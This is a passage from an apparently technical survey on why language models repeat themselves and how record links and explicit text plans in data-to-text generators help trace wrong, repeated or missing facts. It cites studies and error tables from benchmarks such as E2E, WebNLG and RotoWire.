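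Fu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on $R$ that rises with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which other words lead to it. If many words lead to "in", the model will generate "in" often, and each time it may repeat the words that followed it before. They therefore merged pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens and retrained the model. At similar levels of perplexity, the share of words in repeated snippets fell from 41% to 29%. The retrained model still repeated itself in one sample, writing sentence after sentence about a battalion taking part in Operation Iraqi Freedom, with little changed but the month.

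The Markov assumption is a serious weakness, as Xu and colleagues point out. In their example, the word before "oranges" is "love" both times, so a Markov model would give "oranges" the same probability whether or not the sentence had appeared before. Such a model cannot represent self-reinforcement. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models whose word probabilities vary from step to step, but they assume small random variations that average out to zero, whereas self-reinforcement pushes the probabilities in one direction.

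### Learning to copy from the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler explanation in *Repetition In Repetition Out*: models repeat themselves because their training texts do. They sorted each of five datasets by how often its texts reuse a pair of words, divided it into six equal parts, and trained GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and the repetition rate in the output was over ten times that in the training data.

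The parts could differ in other ways, such as topic, so this is only a correlation. Li and colleagues then intervened in the training. Their method, repetition dropout, keeps the text unchanged but randomly stops the model from attending to words that occur more than once, so it has to predict the next word without them. A control model was equally often unable to attend to words chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of repeated word pairs in texts generated with greedy decoding:

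| Training | Wikipedia | Court opinions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.1 | 51.7 | 74.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3 | 38.8 | 63.4 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| Human text | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

This is strong evidence that loops depend on learning to use earlier occurrences of a word. But the intervention also made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, raising perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. Copying helps a model predict real text because the same names and topics recur. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences from a normally trained GPT-2, the probability of words tied to the text's topic fell noticeably, while that of grammatical words such as "the" hardly changed.

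They also tested the inflow explanation. Merging all high-inflow pairs affected 31% of the training words and lowered the repetition rate from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only those that recur within a text affected 8% of the words and lowered the rate nearly as much, to 43.6%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised the rate to 52.4%. Fu and colleagues' remedy therefore seems to work mainly because it removes repetition from the training data.

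A similar test of another training method gave a less clear result. Penalising every word that has already appeared cut the repetition rate from 47.1% to 12.5%. Penalising only repeated words cut it to 17.5%, but penalising the same number of random words also cut it to 23.0%. This suggests that repetition in the data matters but doesn't account for the whole reduction.

Li and colleagues found that larger models looped less, but the gains shrank with size, and the largest model they tested, with 66 billion parameters, still repeated itself a lot. The fine-tuning data made a bigger difference. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a repetition rate of 48% before fine-tuning, 15% after fine-tuning on a common set of instructions and answers, and 54% after fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is about twice as repetitive as the first set. Fine-tuning on less repetitive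 data may be one reason chat models seldom loop, but the two sets also differ in content.

### The components that copy

Induction heads are a likely source of the copying in a transformer. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned Egg Harbor Township and the model writes "Egg" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Harbor" and makes it more probable. This is useful for names, but in a loop every word has an earlier occurrence followed by the same next word, so copying makes further repetition more probable.

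In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked instead at neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward blocks. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they measured how much its average activation rose from the 30 tokens before the loop began to the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the activity of the strongest kept rising as the loop went on. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers.

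These neurons might be active only in response to repetition, so Hiraoka and Inui tested whether they also cause it. Setting them to zero at the start of a loop reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. Zeroing the original neurons made the English models only moderately worse at predicting ordinary text.

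In the opposite test, they added 1 to each repetition neuron's activation while the models wrote texts that had not looped before, and many of these texts now looped. In one, about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence normally and then began to repeat sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons encourage copying from the context. But strengthening random neurons also caused many loops, so this test is less specific. Strengthening several hundred repetition neurons also severely damaged two of the models, raising their perplexities above 100.

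Hiraoka and Inui infer that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem and ask what causes the other 70%. The causes don't divide this neatly, because other components may compensate when the neurons are off, and a loop that needs both a neuron and an attention head would count towards the share of each.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off both kinds of component in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also measured the effect on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They gave the model ten labelled examples and tested whether it could recognise patterns such as XHXH. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of patterns it recognised, and the change in BLEU when it translated into English.

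| Switched off | Loops | Patterns recognised | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | fewer | −2 to −7 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| 250 repetition neurons, last layers | up to 40% fewer | −38 to −68 | −3.6 to −12.0 |
| 31 induction heads | far fewer | −53 to −77 | – |

The middle-layer neurons are the best target for a repair, since switching them off reduced loops and did little other damage. Induction heads are a poor target because switching off random heads also reduced loops to some extent, and switching off more than the top 3% of induction heads made loops more common again.

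Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. Part of their evidence is that switching off both damaged pattern recognition more than switching off either alone. But if the heads worked only through the neurons, switching off either one completely would do as much damage as switching off both. The result fits two partly separate routes just as well, or a single route that each intervention only partly blocked. Hiraoka and Inui had also found no strong match between the layers of the heads and those of the neurons in two of three models. Activation patching could settle this by showing whether the neurons still respond to a loop when the heads' activations are replaced with those from a text without one.

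Other recent work disagrees on how many mechanisms cause repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain it, which would help explain why no single set of components stops every loop. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which loops occur when induction heads outweigh the other heads in scoring the next word. The proposed remedy is to scale these heads down instead of switching them off.

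*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) looks for features linked to repetition, where a feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of directions. A feature can combine the activity of many neurons, so it may isolate repetition better than any single neuron. But as with a probe, finding such a feature does not show that it causes loops.

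### How the explanations fit together

Most of these accounts describe different levels of the same process. Models learn to copy because copying helps them predict their training texts, and induction heads and repetition neurons probably do much of this copying. When the model's output becomes its input, copying reinforces itself, and the decoding strategy affects whether a loop appears. Fu's and Li's accounts compete, however, and the evidence favours Li's.

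The connection between the training data and the components has the least evidence. Li and colleagues did not look inside their models, and the studies of neurons and heads did not change the training. A study could address both by looking for induction heads in a model trained with repetition dropout. If the model has the usual number of induction heads and they work normally, the heads alone do not explain loops.

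### From loops back to repeated facts

Loops are probably a minor problem in data-to-text generation. Holtzman and colleagues expect less repetition in tasks where the input largely determines the output, and Fu and colleagues' results for translation are consistent with this. With greedy decoding, 5% of the words in translations belonged to repeated snippets, compared with 92% in texts that a language model wrote from a single starting word. Loops have more opportunity to occur in a long basketball report than in a sentence about a restaurant.

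Repeated facts need an at least partly different explanation. Hiraoka and Inui counted a text as looping only if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals, which would exclude the airport code that a model gave at both the beginning and the end of its text. The usual remedies miss such cases too. Some systems forbid any three-word sequence from occurring twice, but this would still allow a fact to be repeated in different words, and it would prevent a correct second mention of Egg Harbor Township.

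The airport's location is a less clear case, because the second sentence reuses most of the words of the first. The decoder may have kept no record that it had already stated the location, or it may have written "is located in" and then copied the rest. A researcher could test this by rewording the first sentence to say that travellers will find the airport in that township, then measuring the probability of the second sentence again. If the probability falls sharply, copying was probably responsible. If it hardly changes, the researcher could delete the location from the first sentence. This should make the model much more likely to state the location in the second sentence if it keeps a record of the facts it has stated, and should make little difference if it doesn't.

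## Can a model learn to show which record each phrase describes?

Researchers use probing, patching and attribution to look for the causes of errors in generators that weren't designed to reveal them. If a generator has to pick a record before it writes each phrase, its choices show where each phrase came from. Shen and colleagues' model works this way, which is why they could forbid it to repeat facts. No dataset labels these choices, so the model has to treat them as latent variables, meaning unobserved values that it infers during training.

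*Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2018) includes an error that such a trace could explain. An ordinary encoder-decoder described the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes as "an english mycology and plant pathology, mathematics at the university of uk". The data lists his fields of research and his residence, the UK, but no university. The text alone doesn't show whether the model invented a fact about where he studied or expressed his residence incorrectly.

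### Templates without labels

Wiseman and colleagues built a neural version of a hidden semi-Markov model, which has a fixed set of numbered states. In each state, the model generates a phrase of up to four words, using a decoder that can copy from the records, and then moves to another state. The probability of each move depends on the current state and on the types of record in the input. Training raises the probability of the human text, summed over all the state sequences that could have produced it. After training, Wiseman and colleagues found the most likely state sequence for each training text and kept the 100 most common sequences as templates.

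One of their inputs describes a restaurant called Travellers Rest Beefeater, with a rating of 3 out of 5, a riverside location and a neighbour called Raja Indian Cuisine. With one template, the model called it "a 3 out of 5 rated riverside restaurant near Raja Indian Cuisine", which covers every record. With another, it wrote only that the restaurant is "a place to eat" near Raja Indian Cuisine. With a third, it wrote "a restaurant providing riverside food".

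The state numbers help to explain the strange food description. State 50 produced "riverside" here, and in a training text about a coffee shop called The Golden Palace, it produced "Indian" in the phrase "providing Indian food". The template therefore has a slot for a cuisine, but this input lists none, so the decoder filled the slot with another value. In a fourth template, state 50 produced "3 star" in the phrase "serves 3 star food". Changing the template removes the error while the data and weights stay the same, which is causal evidence that the template led to it.

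Other states are harder to interpret. State 26 produced a price range for The Golden Palace and a customer rating for Travellers Rest Beefeater. Wiseman and colleagues measured consistency by calculating, for each state that mostly produces words from the data, the share of its words that came from its most frequent record type. The average was 81.7% on E2E but 37.5% on WikiBio, where 135 states cover about 1,700 record types. A state number is therefore weak evidence of what a phrase describes on WikiBio.

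The templates also made the text worse. The model scored 55.2 BLEU on the E2E test set, compared with 65.9 for an encoder-decoder. Letting each word depend on all the earlier text raised the score to 59.8.

### One record at a time

Shen and colleagues dropped the numbered states and had the model choose directly among the records. For an expensive pub called Clowns that is not family-friendly, the model picks the name and writes "Clowns". It then picks family-friendliness and writes "is a child-free", picks the price and writes ", expensive", and finally picks the type and writes "pub." While the model writes each phrase, a mask zeroes its attention to every record except the one it picked.

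Before each phrase, the model uses the decoder's state and what it attended to at the end of the previous phrase to compute a probability for every record. The decoder's state reflects all the text so far. The model cannot pick the same record twice in a row, which encourages it to keep the words about one record together.

A text could have come about in many ways, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

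$$p(y\mid X)=\sum_{s}\sum_{c}\prod_{o=1}^{\tau}p(c_o\mid c_{o-1},s_{<o})\;p(s_o\mid s_{<o},c_o)$$

Here $X$ is the set of records, $s$ divides the text $y$ into $\tau$ phrases, and $c$ assigns a record $c_o$ to each phrase $s_o$. The first factor is the probability of picking $c_o$, and the second is the probability of writing $s_o$ from that record and then ending the phrase.

Neighbouring phrases must have different records, so each way of labelling the words with records corresponds to exactly one term of this sum. A text of 20 words about eight records has $8^{20}$ terms, or about $10^{18}$. The model avoids listing them by reusing partial sums. Let $\alpha(i,j)$ be the probability that it has written the first $i$ words and has just finished a phrase about record $j$. Then

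$$\alpha(i,j)=\sum_{p=0}^{i-1}\sum_{q\neq j}\alpha(p,q)\;p(j\mid q,y_{1:p})\;p(y_{p+1:i}\mid j,y_{1:p})$$

where $p$ is the position at which the previous phrase ended and $q$ is that phrase's record. At $p=0$ there is no previous phrase, and the model simply picks its first record. The probability of the whole text is the sum of $\alpha(m,j)$ over all records $j$, where $m$ is the number of words. For the 20-word text, this takes fewer than 14,000 terms. (The formula printed in the paper computes each phrase's probability from $q$ instead of $j$. This contradicts the paper's own definition of the model and is presumably a misprint.)

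A text of two words, "Cotto pub", is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose there are two records, the name and the type, and the model picks the name first with probability 0.6 and the type first with probability 0.4. After the first phrase, only the other record is available. The invented phrase probabilities are:

| Phrase | Written from the name | Written from the type |
|---|---|---|
| "Cotto" at the start | 0.50 | 0.01 |
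| "pub" after "Cotto" | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| "Cotto pub" as one phrase | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The recursion gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha(1,\text{name})&=0.6\times0.50=0.30\\
\alpha(1,\text{type})&=0.4\times0.01=0.004\\
\alpha(2,\text{name})&=0.6\times0.02+0.004\times0.02=0.01208\\
\alpha(2,\text{type})&=0.4\times0.01+0.30\times0.40=0.124
\end{aligned}$$

and the text's probability is 0.01208 + 0.124 = 0.13608. The sensible reading, with "Cotto" from the name and "pub" from the type, contributes 0.12 of this, or 88%.

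Training adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of the total, and each reading influences the adjustment in proportion to its share. The sensible reading therefore has 88% of the influence, and its share will probably grow. The model can learn the links this way without labels, but a wrong reading that started with the largest share would gain in the same way.

### Words that describe nothing, and phrases of the wrong length

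Some phrases, such as "it is" and "and", don't describe any record, and the model tended to assign them to arbitrary ones. Shen and colleagues therefore added a null record, which contains no data. When the model picks it, the decoder has no data to attend to and generates the phrase from the preceding text alone. The null record could also help check the output, because a price or place name in a phrase assigned to it would be suspicious.

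Phrases can also be too long or too short. One text reads "Near the riverside is a French pub called Cotto." If the model treats "is a French pub" as one phrase about the food, the link doesn't show that the phrase also states the type. If it splits "Near the riverside" into three phrases, the location is spread across all three and the text is harder to control.

Shen and colleagues found that the number of phrases depended on the size of the model's parts. A larger decoder led to fewer phrases, and larger word vectors led to more. They stabilised the number with an extra term in the training loss:

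$$\mathcal L=-\log p(y\mid X)+\max\big(|\mathbb E[\tau]-K|,\,1\big)$$

$K$ is the number of records, and $\mathbb E[\tau]$ is the expected number of phrases over the possible readings of the text. With four records, any expected number from 3 to 5 gives the minimum penalty of 1, while 7 gives a penalty of 3. The term works, but it makes the phrase boundaries partly reflect the designers' assumption that a text has about as many phrases as records.

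### Fewer errors

Linking phrases to records makes it possible to enforce rules while the model writes. Shen and colleagues required that no phrase be empty, that no record except the null record be used twice, and that the text not end until every record had a phrase. The model only has to keep a list of the records it has used, and the text needs no correction or reranking afterwards.

Annotators counted the wrong, repeated and missing facts in texts for 120 E2E inputs and 140 WebNLG inputs. The last row gives the counts for two systems with hand-written rules, a template system for E2E and FORGe for WebNLG.

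| Model | E2E wrong | E2E repeated | E2E missing | WebNLG wrong | WebNLG repeated | WebNLG missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and copying | 15 | 1 | 29 | 43 | 26 | 42 |
| Linked phrases, none empty | 0 | 1 | 15 | 26 | 19 | 31 |
| Also no record twice | 0 | 0 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 24 |
| Also every record used | 0 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 4 | 5 |
| Hand-written rules | 0 | 0 | 10 | 29 | 6 | 28 |

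On E2E, the links alone removed all the wrong facts, including errors like the baseline's description of The Mill as "low-priced". The neural templates of Wiseman and colleagues did worse than the baseline on the same inputs, with 19 wrong, 3 repeated and 35 missing facts. With all three rules, the linked model scored slightly higher than the baseline on both datasets, in BLEU and in annotators' fluency ratings.

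The baseline has the same kind of encoder and decoder, so this is a fairly clean comparison of designs and good evidence that attending to many records at once contributes to wrong facts. Like the earlier comparison of architectures, though, it doesn't show why the baseline made any particular error.

On WebNLG, requiring full coverage cut missing facts from 24 to 5, but wrong facts rose from 18 to 23 and repeated facts from 2 to 4. Shen and colleagues explain that a model that has to keep writing has more opportunities to make mistakes. That is plausible, though a difference of five errors over 140 texts could also be chance. Some of the facts omitted earlier may also have been ones the model was bad at expressing, so it got them wrong when it had to include them.

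The rule can also force the model to state what the text has already made clear. In the text about Atlantic City's airport, the first sentence already says that Egg Harbor Township is in New Jersey. With all three rules, the model added that the township is part of Atlantic County, New Jersey, and then that "Egg Harbor Township is a part of New Jersey". A human writer would probably have left out that last triple, as BART left out Turkey.

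### How much does a link explain?

Shen and colleagues describe their model's output as fully interpretable. A link between a phrase and its record is better evidence than an attention map. The decoder can attend only to the chosen record, so the choice is part of how the model computes the phrase. Users can also change the order of the records and get a different text, as Shen and colleagues did for a pub called The Phoenix.

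Links between phrases and records also let a researcher locate an omission, which has no position in an ordinary encoder-decoder. If such a model left out Turkey, the researcher could check, at the start of each phrase, how likely the model was to pick the triple about Turkey. If the model stated a wrong fact, the researcher could check whether it picked the wrong record or described the right one badly, two faults that call for different repairs.

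However, a link to a record doesn't guarantee that the phrase states it. With all three rules in force, the model linked the record that the Phoenix is family-friendly to a phrase consisting of a single full stop. This satisfied the coverage rule, but the text says nothing about families. In all eight of the remaining omissions on the two datasets, the model likewise counted a record as used without stating it. Five of the phrases were only a full stop, and the other three were only the marker that ends the text. Shen and colleagues point out that a simple filter would catch these cases. It would not catch a phrase that contains ordinary words but doesn't express the record.

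The rule against repetition has the same weakness, because it applies to links, not the meaning of the words. One text says twice in one phrase that Amsterdam-Centrum is part of Amsterdam, then calls Amsterdam "the country where eberhard van der laan is the leader". The link can show which triple the model was describing when it wrote "country", but not why it chose that word for a city.

The mask also doesn't fully isolate the chosen record. By the time the model picks The Mill's price, the encoder may have put information about the rating into the price's vectors. To measure this leak, a researcher could keep the chosen record and the text so far fixed, change only the rating, and see whether the probabilities of the price words change. The researcher could also retrain the model with an encoder that reads each record separately. If the retrained model makes as few errors as before and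 links phrases to the same records, the leak probably didn't matter much.

### Matching states to fields

In *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, Li and Rush (2020) kept an ordinary decoder and had it produce a control state before each word. A second network labels the words of the training texts with states. A training penalty encourages this network to give each field of the table its own state and to use that state for words that match the field's value.

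This avoided the neural templates' loss of quality. The model scored 67.1 BLEU on E2E, against 66.3 for the same model without states. Treating the matches as fixed labels scored 69.4 on the development set, against 72.9 for the penalty. Li and Rush noticed that when two fields have the same value, fixed labels often force the wrong choice. Their method also depends on literal matches, so it cannot align "cheap" with a price of less than 10 dollars.

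On E2E, every word the model wrote under a field's state matched that field, and the model used every field. (Li and Rush excluded family-friendliness, since texts never copy its value, "yes" or "no".) On WikiBio, 83% of such words matched. But a text can pass this test and still be false. One input describes Clowns, a coffee shop rated 5 out of 5 that is near Clare Hall. When Li and Rush imposed various sequences of states, one text began "Clare Hall is a 5 star coffee shop near to Clowns". The names and the rating all come from the table, but the text swaps the two places.

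*Latent Template Induction with Gumbel-CRFs* (2020) trains similar states without any matching. Some of them acquired a clear meaning, such as a state that always goes with the customer rating. Others did not. For example, the same pair of states covers both "is located" and "is a family friendly". In three sample texts about the coffee shop Browns Cambridge, the model gave a rating of 5 out of 5 and wrote that the place is not family-friendly, although the data gives a rating of 1 out of 5 and says it is family-friendly. The states correctly indicate that a phrase is about the rating, but they don't help find where the 5 came from.

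*GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues, 2021) is an interface that shows each word's state as a colour and lets the user specify which sequences of states the model may use. In the main example, a user derives a sequence from the sentence "the phoenix is a french pub" and applies it to other restaurants. One of them, Strada, has a one-word name and no listed cuisine. The sequence requires two words for the name and one for the cuisine, so the model writes the name twice and invents a cuisine. Both errors disappear when the user allows a name of any length and makes the cuisine optional.

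The same mismatch produced "riverside food", and the repair confirms the cause. But the user's rule had caused the errors, so the example shows less about the mistakes a model makes when it writes freely. Strobelt and colleagues report that GenNI helped a developer find a bug in the model's code, but they present worked examples and no user study, so it is unclear how much the interface would help other people diagnose errors.

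### Why large language models don't work this way

The models above use recurrent networks trained for one task. Strobelt and colleagues expect their approach to work with larger pre-trained transformers, but they did not test this. Shen was less optimistic, writing in 2022 that interpretable latent variables are increasingly infeasible on top of transformers because every layer mixes information from different positions.

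Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2021) moved the idea to a small transformer in *AGGGEN*. Their model links each statement in the text to up to three triples and hides the other triples from every layer of the decoder. To keep the number of choices manageable, it identifies triples only by their property. The Atasoy input has two triples with the property "residence", one for Turkey and one for Istanbul, so the model could not show which of them a phrase expressed. The encoder also reads all the triples together before the mask is applied, so information from the hidden triples can still leak to the decoder.

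The leak is more serious in a stronger model. Latent-variable models tend to ignore their latent variables when the decoder can predict the text well without them, and Shen calls the resulting instability in training a crucial unresolved problem. A mask should prevent this by making the text depend on which record the model picks. But if a powerful encoder stores most of the input in every record's vectors, the decoder can write much the same text whichever record is picked, and the links no longer show which record each phrase describes. In a model without a separate encoder, the text so far can also carry information about records that are now masked.

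The amount of computation is another obstacle. In the model of Shen and colleagues, the decoder's state depends on the earlier words but not on the chosen record, so a single pass over a training text provides the states for every possible link. In a transformer, masking a record changes the vectors in all the later layers, so each candidate record needs its own computation. Training would be extremely slow for a basketball game with 628 records. People who can only send prompts to a model also cannot mask its attention.

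There was also less reason to try, because fine-tuned T5, which has no latent variables, already had the best results on WebNLG, as Xu and colleagues note. Shen asks whether interpretability is still indispensable if transformers do so well without it. For small inputs, which large models now handle well, it may not be. But knowing which reading the model was describing would still help someone find out why a long weather forecast contains a wrong temperature. A large model can at least list the records it will use before it generates the text, which replaces the latent variable with a written plan that people can read.

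## Do explicit text plans show which step failed?

In their 2020 survey, Faille and colleagues describe neural systems that bring back some steps of the older pipelines as separate modules. One module might produce a text plan, which specifies the facts to state, their order and how they are grouped into sentences. Another might then turn the plan into prose. If the text omits a fact, the plan shows whether the planner or a later module lost it.

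The survey presents written plans and latent variables, such as learned links between phrases and records, as the two main ways to make these models explainable. Unlike latent-variable models, planners usually need labelled plans, which developers often have to produce with complicated rules for a single domain. The survey reviews designs and does not test whether plans help people find errors, but several papers on these systems report relevant results.

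### A planner that keeps every fact

Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019), in *Step-by-Step*, used a non-neural planner that lists all possible plans for each set of WebNLG triples, scores them and picks the best. Even two triples (John was born in London, and John works for IBM) allow 12 plans. The text can use one sentence or two, state either fact first, and express each fact in either direction ("John works for IBM" or "IBM employs John").

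The score multiplies several probabilities estimated from counts in the training data. For example, writers expressed the property "manager" as some form of "is managed by" 68% of the time. Other probabilities cover how writers divide facts into sentences and which properties tend to follow one another.

An encoder-decoder then writes each sentence separately, copying the names from the plan. One input has four facts about Bionico, a Mexican dessert. A plan for it begins with the sentence

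Bionico → ingredient [Granola] → course [Dessert]

and the model wrote "Bionico contains Granola and is served as a Dessert." The plan's second sentence covers the region and the country.

Every plan contains each triple exactly once, so all omissions, contradictions and hallucinations must arise after planning. Moryossef checked 440 triples on familiar topics without knowing which system had written which text. An end-to-end model omitted 41 of them, got 39 wrong, and repeated or invented 29 facts. The system with a plan omitted 6, got 17 wrong, and repeated or invented 3. The plan may not explain the whole difference, because this system also writes one short sentence at a time.

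One remaining fault is in a text about the astronaut William Anders, which gives his birthday as "october October 17th, 1933". The plan contains the date once, so the encoder-decoder must have added the extra month. Moryossef and colleagues suspect the training data, for which a program had matched the names and dates in the human texts with those in the triples. If the program missed the month in one text, the model could have learned to write a month before copying the full date. Correcting the matches and retraining the model would test this.

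### Tracing a faulty sentence in a game report

A planner for game reports also has to decide what to leave out. In *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, Puduppully and Lapata (2021) built one for RotoWire and for MLB, a dataset of baseball reports. A program first lists candidate paragraphs, each about a player, a team, half an inning (in which one team bats), or a pair such as a player and a team. Each candidate contains all the records for its subject. A neural planner picks a sequence of candidates, and an encoder-decoder writes the report from them.

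One of the baseball reports describes the Tampa Bay Rays' 2–1 win over the Boston Red Sox. In its eleventh paragraph, the Red Sox load the bases in the fifth inning with a single, "a walk to Jed Lowrie and a one-out walk to Jed Lowrie". The sentence mistakenly repeats events from the ninth paragraph and has the same batter walk twice.

The planner caused the first fault, the repetition. The plan lists the Red Sox's half of the fifth inning twice, for the ninth and eleventh paragraphs, and the text model only followed it.

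Unlike the first fault, the second must have come from the text model, which added a walk to Lowrie that the records cannot contain. The ninth paragraph comes from the same candidate but mentions only one walk to Lowrie. A team's nine batters take turns, so he could not have batted twice before the bases were loaded with one out.

A developer can confirm both findings by editing the plan and running the text model again. Removing the second entry for the fifth inning should remove the repeated paragraph. Removing the first entry instead would show whether the double walk depends on the earlier paragraph. If the walk then appears only once, the planner's mistake helped cause the text model's mistake.

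Forbidding the planner to use a candidate twice would be easy but could make other reports worse. The same plan also uses the Rays' half of the eighth inning twice, first for a sentence about the winning home run and later for a full account of how it came about. Sports reporters often do this, and Puduppully and Lapata let a baseball plan use each entry up to twice.

The fourth paragraph also wrongly says that the Red Sox have won six of their last seven games, just after mentioning that they lost three in a row to the Rays. The plan for this paragraph lists only the two teams, whose data records cover runs, hits and errors in this game. The text model probably learned from human reports that such a paragraph should mention recent results, and generated some that were not in the data.

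On RotoWire, 97.6% of the facts extracted from this system's reports matched the data, compared with 81.3% for a similar text model with no planner that was given the records of the teams and the four best players. The gap was much smaller on MLB, where the system with the planner reached 94.4% and the one without reached 92.7%.

### How errors build up across modules

The planners described so far select from real records, so they can't get a number wrong or invent a fact. Wrong facts must come from the text model, while the planner can only select badly, order badly or repeat itself. A planner that generates its output word by word can make more kinds of mistakes, as the pipeline built by Castro Ferreira and colleagues shows. It has five steps, and these are their ideal outputs for the input about the football manager Massimo Drago:

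| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Order the triples | club, club, manager |
| Divide them into sentences | [club, club] [manager] |
| Choose the words | ENTITY-1 *play* (past) for the club ENTITY-2 … |
| Fill in names and pronouns | Massimo Drago *play* (past) for the club SSD Potenza Calcio … |
| Set verb forms and articles | Massimo Drago played for the club SSD Potenza Calcio … |

The last step uses rules, and the others use neural networks. Castro Ferreira and colleagues compared this pipeline with an end-to-end model that uses the same type of recurrent network. People rated how clearly each text expressed the data, from 1 to 7.

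| System | BLEU, familiar topics | BLEU, new topics | Meaning, familiar topics | Meaning, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural pipeline | 55.8 | 38.6 | 5.48 | 4.67 |
| End-to-end model | 57.2 | 6.3 | 5.21 | 3.03 |
| FORGe (hand-written rules) | 40.9 | 35.7 | 5.35 | 5.24 |

The two neural systems perform similarly on familiar topics, but the end-to-end model fails on new ones. Given data about the Swedish singer Ace Wilder, an end-to-end model wrote about Elliot See, a test pilot born in Dallas. The pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter." It left out the singer's birth year and that the singer performs solo, two facts whose properties did not occur in the training data. Part of the gap probably comes from names, because on new topics the pipeline inserts them by rule, while the end-to-end model has to generate them.

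Two of the researchers examined 75 inputs and checked whether every property was still present after each step. In the recurrent pipeline, the ordered list was complete for 77% of the inputs, the division into sentences for 73%, and the final text for 67%. If a later step never restores a lost fact, these figures are products of the rates at which each stage keeps everything:

$$\underbrace{0.77}_{\text{ordering}}\times\underbrace{0.95}_{\text{sentences}}\times\underbrace{0.92}_{\text{later steps}}\approx 0.67$$

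Losses accumulate even when each module is good. Five modules that each keep everything 95% of the time would produce a complete text only 77% of the time.

On the same assumption, 70% of the incomplete texts first lost a fact in the first step, 12% when the pipeline divided the facts into sentences, and 18% later. With transformers in place of recurrent networks, only about 3% of the incomplete texts first lost a fact after the sentence division. In Moryossef and colleagues' system, by contrast, every omission arises after planning. The share of errors that arise after planning therefore depends heavily on what the planner can get wrong.

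These figures also suggest replacing neural ordering with a simple program that puts the properties in their most common order from the training data, because such a program cannot drop any of them. A pipeline made entirely of such simple modules produced complete texts for 75% of the inputs, more than either neural pipeline. If simple modules handled ordering and sentence division, and the neural modules did the rest as reliably as before, about 92% of the texts would be complete. The real figure would probably be lower, since inputs that are hard to order may also be hard to put into words.

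The pipeline accumulates errors but is no worse than the end-to-end model. The end-to-end model produced complete text for only 47% of the inputs, and 41% of its texts contained additional facts, compared with 1% of the pipeline's texts.

### Does the text follow the plan?

A plan can help explain a text only if the text depends on it. In these systems, the text model gets the data only through the plan, which makes the plan the kind of bottleneck that Mueller considers favourable for finding causes. The text can still depart from the plan, and each of the three studies measured how often it does.

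Moryossef and colleagues checked whether each sentence contained all the names and values in its plan. On familiar topics 98.9% did, compared with 66.7% on new topics. Whenever all the names were present, they were in the planned order, even when the researchers replaced the best plan with a random one from the top 10%. Since they changed the plan but not the facts, this is causal evidence that the plan determines the order of the text.

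Puduppully and Lapata inferred the plan each generated report seemed to follow and compared it with the actual plan. The players, teams and innings in the two plans matched with an F1 score above 98% on RotoWire and above 94% on MLB. Castro Ferreira and colleagues found lower adherence, with 81% of the recurrent pipeline's texts keeping the decisions of the earlier steps.

Most of these checks cover only names and their order, which reveal little about meaning. For example, Moryossef and colleagues print the output "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders." The plan put the spacecraft first and marked the relation as reversed, so a correct sentence would have been "Apollo 8 had William Anders as a crew member." The faulty sentence passes the check because both names are in the planned order.

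A text can also use the right candidates from a plan but misstate their records. In one of Puduppully and Lapata's basketball reports, the Lakers make 30% of their three-point shots. The correct figure is 24%, and 30% is the figure for their opponents, the Jazz. A baseball report names Alan Embree as the pitcher for a play that Joe Blanton pitched. Embree pitched the next play. The names and numbers in both plans were correct, so these errors arose in the text model.

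### A selector in front of a language model

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation*, apply the same idea to pre-trained models. Their selector picks entities and triples from the input, and templates turn the chosen triples into simple sentences. A fine-tuned BART or T5 then generates the final text from these sentences. They tested the system on RotoWire-FG, an extended and cleaned version of RotoWire. Three graduate students rated reports on 30 games, using a scale from 0 to 5.

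| Model | Facts that match the table | Human report's facts included | BLEU | Accuracy rating | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 92.8% | 56.1% | 23.3 | 3.17 | 4.20 |
| T5 with selector | 97.2% | 70.0% | 26.9 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| BART | 94.7% | 57.2% | 24.5 | 3.37 | 4.27 |
| BART with selector | 97.5% | 71.4% | 28.7 | 4.03 | 3.73 |

The selector made the reports more accurate and more complete, but less fluent. An older model with no selector had an even higher share of matching facts, 98.9%, though its reports included fewer of the facts that human writers chose.

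Liu and colleagues say that their system is highly interpretable, but they did not test this directly. They measure interpretability by the accuracy of the selected facts, which they compute by comparing the generated report with the table and the human report. A system could score well and still write sentences that don't match the facts it selected. Researchers could test interpretability better by changing one selected triple and checking whether the matching statement changes. They could also give people faulty reports, with and without the selected triples, and measure how often people identify the module that caused the error.

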